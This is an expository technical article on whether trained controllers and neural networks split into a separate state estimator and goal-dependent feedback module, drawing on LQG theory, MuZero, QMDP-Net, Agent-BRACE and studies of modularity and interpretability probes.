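| The estimate divided by l | 1/6, 1, −1/6 | 1/4, 1, −1/8 | 1/3, 1, −1/9 |

The four networks in each column behave identically. The one that stores the estimate is the only one whose input weight does not depend on the goal and whose output weight does not depend on the noise. When the hidden unit holds the action, as in the one-line heater, the output weight is always 1, and the input weight depends on both the goal and the noise. When it holds the estimate divided by l, the input weight is always 1, and the output weight depends on both the goal and the noise. The recurrent weight depends on both in every row, because T cannot change it when there is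 only one hidden unit.

In continuous time, the value-gradient network's output matrix is −R⁻¹Bᵀ, which contains R, the penalty on effort, but not Q, the penalty on being away from the setpoint. If an engineer raised Q to make the controller hold the state more tightly, P would change, and so would the recurrent and input matrices. The output matrix would stay the same, even though it looks most like the part that acts.

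Many modern recurrent networks could in principle work this way. Leeftink and colleagues require that, for given readings and actions, the new hidden state be a linear function of the old one plus a constant. Linear recurrent networks meet this requirement, as do state-space models such as S5 and Mamba-2. The older LSTM and GRU networks do not, because their updates are nonlinear in the hidden state. The requirement concerns only a network's form, so a network that meets it may not end up storing value gradients after training.

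A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of hidden activations, so it could not distinguish the first two rows of the table in a single trained network. If it can extract the estimate, it can also extract P times the estimate, and vice versa. The difference shows only when one compares networks trained for different cost functions or has an independent reason to care about how the units are scaled and mixed.

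### Writing a split for any controller

So far all the networks have been optimal, and each has come from an estimator and a feedback gain. But one can write nearly any working controller in that form, optimal or not. Antsaklis (1987), in *Observer Based Block Realizations of Stabilizing Output Controllers*, notes that an engineer can rewrite a stabilizing controller, which keeps the system from running away, as one based on an observer. Alazard and Apkarian (1999), in *Exact observer-based structures for arbitrary compensators*, give techniques for finding an observer-based or LQG form of a controller with any number of internal variables. They wanted this form because it can be simpler to implement and need less memory.

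Zhang, Ukil and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity for Evaluating the Robust Linear Observer's Performance under Coprime Factors Uncertainty*, set out two ways to do this. An engineer can fix the feedback gain in advance and put everything else into a dynamic estimator with whatever extra memory it needs. The engineer can instead fix the estimation gain and put everything else into dynamic feedback, so that the action depends on both the current estimate and a filtered record of past prediction errors.

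The optimal controller for the example plant is usually described with k = 1/3 and l = 1/2. The same controller can also be described with a feedback gain of 1, so that it always cancels the whole of its estimate, if the estimator is changed to match. A gain of 1 would be the best choice if effort carried no penalty. The new estimator has a second memory, q, and its estimate is x-hat minus two thirds of q. At each step, q keeps two thirds of its value and gains half of the surprise.

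If both memories start at zero, q always equals the usual estimate, x-hat, while the controller is running, so the new estimate is a third of x-hat. When x-hat is 6, the new estimate is 2, and cancelling all of it takes an action of −2. This still qualifies as an estimator because Zhang and colleagues require only that the estimation error go to zero when there is no noise. Without noise, the surprises shrink to zero, q does too, and the new estimate approaches the true state, whatever actions are applied.

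The estimation gain can instead be set to 1, which would be best if the sensor were perfect. The estimator then sets its next estimate to the latest reading plus the latest action. The acting part needs its own memory, d, which halves at each step and then drops by half of the surprise. The acting part adds d to the estimate and cancels a third of the total. If the estimate is 6 and d is 0, the action is −2. If the reading is 8, the next estimate is 8 − 2 = 6 and d becomes −1. The total is then 5 and the next action is −5/3, the same as in the usual description.

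The same controller can therefore be described as one that limits effort and estimates the state well, one that does not penalise effort but underestimates the state, or one that treats a noisy sensor as perfect and then corrects for the noise in the acting part. Other choices of the fixed gain give further descriptions. In the version with a fixed feedback gain, Zhang and colleagues' proof requires that gain to have full column rank, so that different estimates always lead to different actions. A plant with ten state variables and a single action fails this condition. The version with a fixed estimation gain does not require it.

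An analyst can rule out most of these descriptions by requiring the estimate to be the true average of the state given the history, as the theorem's x-hat is. To do this, the analyst must know the noise, as in the example where the two gains were swapped. The analyst must also assume that the controller's estimate is the best possible, which is a strong assumption about a network that may not be optimal. An analyst learns very little from merely finding an estimator and a gain that together reproduce a controller's behaviour, because such a pair almost always exists.

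### A transformer that approximates the same controller

The networks above all carry a hidden state from one step to the next. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, instead keeps a list of past items and combines them by *attention*, a weighted average in which each item's weight depends on how well it matches the current one.

In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) built a transformer by hand that comes as close as desired to the best LQG controller. Its input is a list of recent pairs, each containing one of the transformer's own earlier estimates and the reading that went with it. The transformer applies the Kalman filter's update to each pair to get a candidate for the next estimate. It gives each candidate a weight that decreases with its squared distance from the candidate for the latest pair. The new estimate is the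 weighted average of all the candidates.

The number β sets how fast the weights fall off. Suppose the list has two pairs. The older gives a candidate of 6, and the latest gives 5, which is what the Kalman filter would calculate. With β = 1, the older candidate gets about 27 per cent of the weight, so the new estimate is 5.27. With β = 5, it gets less than 1 per cent, and the estimate is 5.007. The transformer therefore approximates the Kalman filter by considering several past moments and giving nearly all the weight to candidates that agree with the latest one. Goel and Bartlett prove that for any tolerated error, a large enough β keeps the transformer's estimates within that error at every step, however long it runs. Halving the tolerated error at most quadruples the β their bound gives.

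Control is harder than estimation because the errors feed back. A slightly wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong action, which changes the state and all later readings, so a small error could grow. Goel and Bartlett rule this out by treating the gap between the transformer's estimate and its latest candidate as a small disturbance to the ordinary LQG system, which is stable and keeps such disturbances from building up. With a large enough β, the plant's state stays as close as one likes to its path under the best LQG controller, and the cost comes as close as one likes to the minimum.

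The feedback gain again appears in two places. It multiplies the estimate to give the action, and it also appears in the update that produces the candidates, because each candidate must account for the action the controller took. The attention block therefore depends on the costs as well as the noise, although it is used to estimate the state.

This transformer contains an explicit estimate only because Goel and Bartlett designed it to produce one at each step and use it as input at later steps. They distinguish between what a transformer can represent and what it learns from data, and their proofs cover only the first. A transformer trained to control the same plant might reach nearly the same cost through a different computation.

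## How separate modules can carry a solution that does not separate

An engineer can build a controller from two separate modules even when the best solution to its problem does not split into an estimator and a feedback gain. Such problems are easy to find, because small changes to the LQG problem can make the separation theorem no longer apply.

### Too little memory

The theorem assumes that the controller can store as many numbers as the plant has state variables. If the plant has thousands of state variables, a designer may have to use a controller that stores fewer numbers.

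In the extreme case, the controller has no memory and sets each action to −g times the reading it has just seen. For the example plant (R = 6, V = 2), the best g is about 0.21. The average cost per step is then 4.19, compared with 4 for the best controller that sees the same readings and has a memory.

An analyst can still write this rule as an estimate followed by a gain. The best estimate of the state from a single reading is the reading times X / (X + V), where X is the variance of the state. If the state is rarely far from zero, a large reading probably contains a lot of sensor error. Here X is 2.88, so the estimate is 0.59 times the reading, and the action is −0.36 times the estimate.

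But X depends on how strongly the controller acts. If R rises to 12, the best controller acts more weakly, X rises to 3.43, and the guess becomes 0.63 times the reading. A reading of 10 now gives a guess of 6.3 instead of 5.9, although the sensor and the noise are the same. The noise also affects the feedback gain, which rises from 0.36 to 0.40 if R stays at 6 and V rises to 6. With enough memory, neither effect occurs, because the estimator then depends on the variance of the estimation error, which the actions cannot change.

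A controller with some memory, but not enough, has the same problem. Hyland and Bernstein's *optimal projection equations* of 1984 give the conditions that the best such controller must satisfy. In continuous time, two of the four equations are

AS + SAᵀ + W − S CᵀV⁻¹C S + τ⊥ (S CᵀV⁻¹C S) τ⊥ᵀ = 0

AᵀP + PA + Q − P BR⁻¹Bᵀ P + τ⊥ᵀ (P BR⁻¹Bᵀ P) τ⊥ = 0

Without their last terms, these are the continuous-time versions of the estimation and control Riccati equations. The matrix τ projects the state onto the part that fits in the controller's memory, and τ⊥ = I − τ keeps the rest.

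Suppose the cart's controller has only one memory unit, which stores position plus twice velocity. If the position is 3 and the velocity is 1, the unit stores 5, and the controller acts as if the position were 5 and the velocity 0. Turning (3, 1) into (5, 0) is a projection, because repeating it changes nothing. It is an *oblique* projection, because an orthogonal one would drop the velocity and give (3, 0).

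The other two equations determine which projection is best. One describes how much the memory's contents vary in each direction, and contains the feedback gain. The other describes how much each direction matters to future costs, and contains the Kalman gain. The projection therefore depends on both the costs and the noise, and it appears in all four equations, so an engineer has to solve them together. There may be several solutions. If the memory is as large as the plant's state, the projection τ is the identity matrix, the extra terms vanish, and two teams can again work independently.

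As with the heater, a builder could still put the memory and the output weights on separate circuit boards, but the numbers on each board would depend on both the costs and the noise.

### When the action affects the sensor

Separation can also fail when the controller has plenty of memory. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, kept the rest of the LQG problem but let the action multiply the state in the sensor equation. With one state variable and one action, this is

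y(t) = (C₀ + C₁ u(t)) x(t) + v(t)

*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heat sensor on an electrical circuit, where the heat is proportional to the current times the voltage. If the controller sets the voltage to zero, the current can't be inferred from the sensor's reading.

They also describe a plant with two actions, one of which moves the state while the other only switches on the sensor, at a cost. The separated controller chooses the actions that would be best if it could see the state, so it never switches on the sensor and never gets any information.

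The separated controller can fail in a less obvious way with a single action. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), two actions are left, and the objective weights squared state and squared action equally. The current state estimate is 5, with an error variance of 5. The sensor reads (3 + u) times the state, plus noise with a variance of 0.2. If the state were visible, the best action would be −0.6 times the state, so the separated controller applies −3. This makes 3 + u zero, so the reading contains only noise.

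The table compares this action with others. It leaves out costs that are the same for every action.

| Action | Cost of the action and of the estimate it leads to | Variance left after the reading | Cost of that variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (separated controller) | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| −2.9 or −3.1 | 15.025 | 4 | 2 | 17.025 |
| −2.6 or −3.4 | 15.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| −2 or −4 | 17.5 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 17.6 |

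The separated controller's action is a *local maximum* of the cost, so a small change in either direction lowers the cost. Sattar and colleagues prove that this happens when the LQG action exactly cancels the observation and the sensor noise is small enough compared with the uncertainty about the state. They also prove that the best action is not in general a linear function of the estimate, even with a constant added. In the example, −2.6 and −3.4 are equally good when the estimate is exactly 5. As the estimate rises past 5, the best action jumps from about −2.6 to about −3.4, which no linear formula can reproduce.

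*Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (Choi, Dean and Sattar, 2026) compares the separated controller with one that plans ahead using both its estimate and its uncertainty, in simulations with six state variables. On a plant made of three identical blocks, the planning controller cut the average penalty on state error and control effort over 300 steps from 930 to 569. The effort part of the penalty rose from 54 to 146, but the state stayed much closer to zero. On a randomly generated plant, the total penalty fell from 127 to 106. The advantage shrank when effort was heavily penalized, when the sensor worked well without any action, or when the plant was more stable, so the separated controller is often a reasonable approximation.

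A weaker kind of separation still holds in these problems. The Kalman filter still gives the exact distribution of the state if it accounts for the chosen actions. Sattar and colleagues point out that a controller can therefore calculate this distribution first and then choose its action. An engineer could put the filter in its own module, which would not need to contain the costs.

The acting module would need to contain facts about the sensor as well as the costs, because to compare actions it must predict how much each one will reveal. If the noise variance in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the best actions would be −2.7 and −3.3, even with the same estimate, uncertainty and costs. The two modules would still be separate, but the acting module would contain both the goal and a model of the sensor.

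### A filter and a planner trained together

When a problem is too hard to solve exactly, training can make the contents of the modules even harder to label. *QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) describes a network for simulated robots that have a map and a goal but are unsure where on the map they are. A filter module holds a probability for each place the robot might be, together called the belief, and updates it after every action and sensor reading. A planner module calculates how good each action would be at each place. It uses learned rewards and learned transition probabilities, which describe where each action leads. The network averages these values, weighted by the belief, and picks an action.

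This way of choosing actions, called QMDP, is an approximation. It treats the robot's uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

Karkus and colleagues trained the two modules together to imitate an expert. For the navigation tasks, they trained the network on 10,000 random environments and tested it on 500 new ones. The expert was the same QMDP algorithm with the true model of the robot and its rewards, and the training set contained only its successful runs. They never gave the network the true model. The table gives percentage success rates on three of the tasks. The last column is for a version with a general-purpose recurrent network in place of the filter.

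| Task | QMDP with the true model | QMDP-net | Filter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 × 18 grid with unreliable moves and sensors | 98.1 | 98.8 | 23.8 |
| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2 | 98.0 | 9.8 |
| Hallway2, a standard test designed to defeat QMDP | 37.3 | 82.9 | 82.8 |

The built-in filter helped greatly on the grid and in the maze. But the network did not beat its expert by learning the true model more accurately. On the 18 × 18 grid, the transition probabilities in the filter differed from those in the planner, although both described the same robot. The planner's versions of the actions did not match the real ones. The learned rewards were sensible, positive at the goal and negative at obstacles, but not the true rewards either. Karkus and colleagues found that forcing the two modules to share one set of transition probabilities could make the robot perform worse.

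Karkus and colleagues showed why a wrong model can help by changing the planner's model by hand. In the maze, turning left may be good from some of the places where the robot might be and bad from others, and turning right the reverse. On average, both turns look worse than staying put, so the robot stays where it is, learns nothing and gets stuck. When they multiplied the model's penalty for staying put by 50 and its penalty for turning right by 10, the success rate of plain QMDP rose from 63.2 to 93.0 per cent.

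The penalty for right turns made up for the planner's failure to value information; nobody wanted the robot to avoid right turns. Someone who took the planner's rewards to be the robot's goal would get the goal wrong, even though the rewards were in a clearly labelled place. Karkus and colleagues chose these penalties themselves but suggest that end-to-end training can find similar corrections.

### A world model trained to predict value

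MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, uses three separate networks. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second, the dynamics network, predicts how this list changes after each action and what reward follows. The third predicts future reward, called the value, and suggests actions. Training requires the dynamics network only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and the actions that MuZero's own search selects. It does not have to predict the next board or screen, so it is not necessarily the part that holds the facts about the game.

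In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) define precisely what such a model should get right. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected total reward from following it from there, with later rewards counting for less. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment, in every state. Grimm and colleagues prove that if this holds for every deterministic policy, planning with the model gives an optimal policy for the real environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in these values.

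Many models can pass this test. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for reaching a door, and a lamp in the corridor switches on and off without affecting the robot. A model in which the lamp never changes still gives every policy the right value. If the owner later rewards the robot for standing in the light, the same model gives wrong values, because the old goal did not require it to include the lamp's changes.

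In practice, the model also depends on which actions the agent tends to choose. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From situations the agents reached in play, the researchers tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two, and compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence with the true total. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

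He and colleagues also used models from one stage of training to evaluate policies from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where they looked ten steps ahead, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because they looked only five steps ahead.

These errors limit what MuZero can find by planning. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy network gives high probability. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates in the search with random play inside the model, and ran the search with and without the policy network. Without it, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, planning worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. The policy network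 helps partly because it keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

The dynamics network is therefore a separate module whose accuracy depends on the reward and on the policy that collected its training data. These experiments did not test how well it would work with a different reward. But a new reward would often require unfamiliar actions, and the model was least reliable on those even under the original reward.

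### A belief module that receives the goal

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits a language-model agent into a belief model and a policy model. The belief model keeps a list of short written claims about the environment, each with one of seven labels ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". The policy model reads this list, the goal and the latest observation, and chooses an action without the full transcript, which would keep growing.

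They tested the agent on three kinds of text-based game, such as finding an object in a maze, after training it on only one of them. With a model of about 3 billion parameters, the agent succeeded in 72.8 per cent of games on average, compared with 58.3 per cent for a single model trained to choose actions directly. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79.3 and 74.0 per cent, although the single model did better on the cooking game.

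This division looks very much like an estimator and a controller, and people can read the message that passes between them. But the belief model receives the goal as an input every time it updates the list. Its training also depends on the goal, because Singh and colleagues compute its reward by averaging four quantities: the agent's success at the task, the consistency of the updates, the accuracy of the claims and how varied the use of the labels is.

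If the goal is to find a key, the belief model could list only places where the key might be. Every claim could be true and every label appropriate, and the list would still reveal what the agent was looking for. The labels did become better calibrated as each game went on, so the list contained information about the world, but this does not show that the choice of claims is independent of the goal.

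### How little communication it takes to mix two modules

In all these systems, designers decided in advance what each module was for. Béna and Goodman tested how far the wiring alone makes modules take on separate jobs. Their network had to output one of two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even. Each digit-reading module therefore needed to send only a single bit, which was whether its digit was odd or even.

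In an earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons and three measures of specialisation:

- **Retraining.** They put a bottleneck of five neurons after each module, retrained only the connections from the bottleneck to the output, and checked how well the module could name each digit.
- **Weight selection.** They looked for the 5 per cent of the network's weights that were best at naming one digit, and counted how many were in each module.
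- **Correlation.** They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

The retraining and correlation measures of specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible links between the modules existed, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible in each direction. The weight-selection measure did not rise much until fewer than about 11 per cent of the links existed.

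The 2025 experiments used *ablation* instead of weight selection. Béna and Goodman trained a separate network to name the digits from the activity of both modules, then silenced one module and measured how much performance dropped. The three measures again followed similar trends.

The modules could also specialise when both saw both digits, but only if each had too few neurons to recognise both. When the two digits were often the same, specialisation largely disappeared, because one digit was then a good clue to the other. In networks with many links, specialisation dropped within a single run as soon as the modules began to communicate.

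In some networks, each module had its own output, and the more confident output determined the answer. One module often took over all the decisions and learned to recognise both digits, while the other supplied context. The task suggested a different division of labour, and the three measures did not detect this one. Testing only for the expected division can therefore miss the one that training produces.

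The thresholds may not apply to controllers, whose modules may need to exchange much more than one bit at each step. Very sparse links would then be impractical.

### What separate wiring guarantees

Separate wiring does limit communication. If the acting module has no sensors of its own, everything it learns from the readings must pass through the link, so recording the link gives a complete record of what the module received. Agent-BRACE does not quite meet this condition, because its policy model also sees the latest observation.

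An engineer can also test how the acting module uses the message by cutting the link or replacing the message and seeing how the actions change. In the example plant, suppose one box sends its estimate to another, which multiplies it by −1/3 to get the action. Changing the message from 6 to 12 then changes the action from −2 to −4. In Agent-BRACE, a person could rewrite one of the claims in the list.

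Neither guarantee means that one module holds only facts and the other only goals. Whether they divide this way depends on the problem, the inputs each module receives and what the training rewards. A narrow link between the modules can even force the one that reads the sensors to take the goal into account. In a plant with ten state variables, ten sensors and one action, the link might carry only one number per step. The sensor module then cannot send ten estimates or ten readings, so for the controller to be optimal, it must combine the readings in a way that depends on the cost function, for example by calculating the action itself. The other module may then only pass the action on to the plant.

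## What has been found inside trained networks

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a trained controller contains a separate estimator and feedback gain. The closest experiment tests what a recurrent network keeps in its memory. Leeftink and colleagues argue that the hidden state needs to hold only the part of a belief about the world that determines the best action, which they identify as the value gradient. The value gradient measures how much a change in the state would improve future performance, and a good controller weighs that improvement against the effort of making the change.

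The paper shows by algebra that a network can work this way and be optimal for the LQG problem. It then uses a nonlinear plant to test whether training produces such a memory.

### State or value gradient?

The system being controlled is the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a nerve cell with two variables, a voltage and a slower recovery variable. Without control, it oscillates indefinitely. The controller receives only voltage readings and has to bring both variables to zero.

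Leeftink and colleagues computed 500 optimal trajectories, which gave them the true state and value gradient at every moment. They separately trained networks on the same cost by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards or costs. They used six types of recurrent cell, each with 64 hidden units, and trained each type from ten random starts. They then ran the trained networks from the starting points of the optimal trajectories and fitted a linear formula that predicts the optimal value gradient from the hidden state. They fitted it on 80 per cent of the trajectories and scored it on the rest using R², the share of the variation in the value gradient that the formula accounts for.

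A high probe score proves little by itself. In the LQG problem, the value gradient is P times the state, so a linear probe that can find one can always find the other. In the nerve-cell model, the relationship is only mildly curved, and a linear formula applied to the true optimal state scores 0.870. A network that tracked the state perfectly and stored nothing else would get the same score, so only the remaining 13 per cent of the variation can distinguish the two hypotheses.

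A straight line can account for most of the variation even in a strongly curved relationship. Suppose the state x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the value gradient is x³. This curve is flat in the middle and steep at the ends, yet the best straight line accounts for 84 per cent of its variation.

The table gives the average scores. Leeftink and colleagues recomputed the ceiling for the states each network visited, so the margins are not simply the score minus 0.870.

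| Cell type | Score, trained on reward only | Margin over ceiling | Score with an added loss | Margin over ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

When trained on reward alone, only S6, a state-space model, scored clearly above its ceiling, which is the score perfect state tracking would give. The LSTM scored far below its ceiling, and the other four networks scored close to theirs. Ordinary training therefore usually left no sign of a value gradient beyond what the state alone provides. These scores don't show that the memories held a clean state estimate, because a blurred copy of the value gradient could also score 0.87.

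A score above the ceiling is also ambiguous. In the x³ example, a memory with one unit for x and another for x⁵ would score 0.99, although neither unit holds the value gradient. Networks with curved activation functions may well contain functions of the state like x⁵ for other reasons.

The added loss makes the value gradient part of the training objective. Alongside the network that acts, Leeftink and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The slope of the critic's prediction estimates the value gradient, and the added loss penalises the acting network when a linear formula cannot recover this slope from its hidden state. With this loss, every cell type except the LRU rose clearly above its ceiling. The GRU scored highest, although its equations lack the form the theory requires. The contents of the memory therefore depended more on the training objective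 than on the type of cell.

With the added loss, the score for reading the state from the GRU's memory rose from 0.929 to 0.985, and the LSTM's rose from 0.810 to 0.971, so the memory did not lose information about the state when it encoded the value gradient. The loss also improved the average reward of all three cell types that Leeftink and colleagues trained to make two simulated humanoid robots walk, though S6 gained only a little. Mixing information about the costs into the memory evidently doesn't have to make a controller worse.

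A direct test would compare networks trained on the same plant, changing only the cost function for some networks and only the sensor noise for others. If the networks had separate parts, changing the cost function would alter one part and changing the noise would alter another, after allowing for similarity transformations. Leeftink and colleagues kept the cost function and the sensor the same in the nerve-cell experiment, so the experiment can't show whether any part of the memory stays fixed when the goal changes.

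### Acting first, estimating later

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, followed recurrent networks as they learned to control a plant consisting of a mass on a line. The network receives only the mass's position and sets the force on it, with the goal of bringing it to rest at zero. The velocity is a hidden variable to infer, but the plant has no noise, so there is no noisy sensor to discount.

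The networks, each with 100 neurons, went through three stages. At first they pushed the mass back in proportion to its position, which helps for a while and then fails. If the force is −0.04 times the position, for example, the mass swings back and forth, and its swings grow by about 2 per cent per step. After 50 steps, the length of a training run, they are 2.7 times as large. With a weaker push, the swings still grow, but more slowly.

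The loss then hardly changed for a long time. During this plateau the networks began to use past positions as well as the current one, so they could account for velocity. The plateau ended when the networks could make the mass settle, though only after many oscillations. In the last stage they learned to bring it to rest quickly and smoothly.

The networks therefore had a rule for acting before they could estimate the velocity, and then had to improve both together. Ger and Barak attribute the plateau to a conflict in which changes that improved control over the next few steps tended to make the mass less stable in the long run. The output weights could grow only once the recurrent weights supported an estimate of the velocity. An engineer who knows the plant can calculate the two gains of an LQG controller in either order, but the networks could not learn estimation and control independently.

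A network can use velocity without having a unit that represents it. In the simplified network that Ger and Barak analyse, all the information carried from one step to the next passes through a single number. Suppose this number is proportional to the previous position, and the network applies

force = −0.5 × position + 0.4 × previous position

This rule brings the mass to rest. An observer could rewrite it as −0.1 times the position minus 0.4 times the change in position since the last step, and call that change a velocity estimate. But the network has only the weights 0.5 and 0.4, much as the one-line heater has only three knobs.

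Ger and Barak also describe each network by an effective feedback gain. They record the true position and velocity during a run, then find the two coefficients that best predict the force from those measurements. These coefficients summarise the progress of learning well. But they describe how the network and the mass behave together, and a researcher could fit them to any controller that moves the mass, whatever its internal layout.

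They also trained identical networks to imitate a finished controller on random inputs, without connecting them to the mass. These networks ended with nearly the same effective gain but reached it differently. Partway through training, they became much worse at controlling the real mass while their imitation was still improving.

### A memory learned from costs

Ger and Barak let their networks mix the two jobs. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, instead used an algorithm that learns the memory and the feedback gain in separate steps. Their mathematical analysis shows exactly what a memory contains when it is trained to predict only costs.

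The learner starts without knowing the plant, the sensor or the noise. It applies random actions and records them along with the readings and costs. It then finds the quadratic function of recent readings and actions that best predicts the cost of the next few steps. From this function it extracts a matrix that compresses the recent history into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. It estimates how the latent state changes over time and calculates a feedback gain from the control Riccati equation. Tian and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is close to optimal, with an excess cost that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the recording.

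The latent state is the Kalman filter's estimate multiplied by a matrix that depends on the cost function, then rotated by an unknown amount. Suppose the state consists of the temperature errors in two rooms, a nursery and a hall, which lose heat at the same rate and do not affect each other. The cost function weights squared error nine times as heavily in the nursery, so the matrix scales the nursery estimate three times as much as the hall estimate. If the owner starts to care equally about both rooms, the same method will learn a different latent state, although the thermometers and the noise have not changed.

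This controller looks factored because it has one matrix for its memory and another for its gain, but both matrices depend on the goal. Tian and colleagues wrote the division into two matrices into the algorithm, so it was not learned.

The unknown rotation is another example of the freedom to choose coordinates, and here it causes a practical problem. In a version modelled on MuZero, the learner also predicts the next latent state, and this prediction is again trained only on the costs that follow. These costs depend on the latent state's length but not its direction, so the prediction can be rotated relative to the latent state that the learner computes from the next readings. Tian and colleagues add a step to align the two. MuZero itself avoids the problem by predicting costs several steps ahead.

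Their proof also requires every part of the state to affect the costs eventually, because a learner given only costs cannot detect a part that never affects them.

### Modules that single neurons do not show

If training can leave a memory in rotated coordinates, researchers who inspect one neuron at a time may miss modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity. A network is modular at the unit level if different functions use different neurons. It is modular at the orthogonal level if a rotation of the activity would separate the functions. At the linear level, separating them may also require stretching and shearing, as a general similarity transformation allows. The cart network whose units hold the sum and the difference of position and velocity isn't modular at the unit level, but a rotation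 (with a change of scale) separates the two quantities.

To check that a separation is real, Saha and colleagues look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs only function A and damage to part B impairs only function B. They set one part of the activity to zero at every step and measure how accurately the network performs each function. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on function A and 10 on function B, while removing part B lowers it by 50 on function B and 5 on function A. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

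In one study, recurrent networks with 256 neurons were trained on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. The main comparison is between two unrelated tasks. In one, the network reports the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Networks with the softplus activation function, whose outputs are never negative, had a modularity index of 0.59 at the level of individual neurons. Networks with the tanh function, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, had an index of 0.00 at that level, but 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. Earlier researchers had concluded from the individual neurons that such tanh networks were not modular.

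Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could produce a separation where none existed, using networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Their fitted maps gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. In the same networks, a linear formula could predict the strength of the motion or colour signal quite well from a single direction, but removing one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

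All these experiments separated one task from another, not estimation from control. A network does two tasks on separate trials, whereas a controller estimates and acts at every step, and its actions depend on its estimates. Damaging the estimator therefore also impairs the actions, even in a controller built with separate modules for estimation and control. To find a double dissociation, a researcher would need to measure the accuracy of the estimates and the quality of the control separately.

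Saha and colleagues also tried pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the best general linear map, the index never rose above about 0.05 in the softplus networks or 0.002 in the tanh networks. Acting on an estimate overlaps with making one in much the same way, so a low index for a controller would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the two functions share machinery or only that one depends on the other's output.

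### The same picture from different networks

Some networks may be so disorganised that no change of coordinates would reveal cleanly separated parts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that conventional training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if several unconnected mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled if changing one feature disturbs unrelated features. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

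Their main example is a small network that draws a skull. It takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture is a complete record of its behaviour. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each generation. Kumar and colleagues gave a network with the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

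In the Picbreeder network, the same parts produce the left and right halves of the skull, and changing a single weight may open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the network trained to produce the same image, symmetry appears only at the final layer, and changing a single weight distorts the picture. Knowing exactly what a network outputs was therefore not enough to tell whether a simple edit to it would have a simple effect.

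The trained network might still look tidy in rotated coordinates, like the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely, because many of its neurons contain fine patterns that don't resemble any part of a skull. They also looked at the activity along the directions in which it varies most. Those need not be the directions that best separate the features, so this check is weaker than a search for a separating map. Better evidence is that moving all the weights in random directions also distorted the trained network's picture, while the Picbreeder skull changed in meaningful ways. That result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates for the neurons.

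The two skull networks were produced in unusual ways. One came from Picbreeder, where people picked the variations they liked, which favoured networks in which small weight changes gave interesting pictures. The other was trained by gradient descent only to match the target closely. The comparison therefore shows that training history can make a large difference to a network's internals when the output is the same, but not how disorganised a large network trained on varied data would be.

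Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference matters when a network has to learn something new. Their simplest case is |x|, whose graph is a V with its point at zero. A network built by hand computes both arms of the V and then scales them with a shared weight. Lehman and Stanley retrained it on the right arm only, towards a shallower slope and back, 20 times. The hand-built network preserved the left arm much better than networks trained from scratch, provided the slope changed in small steps.

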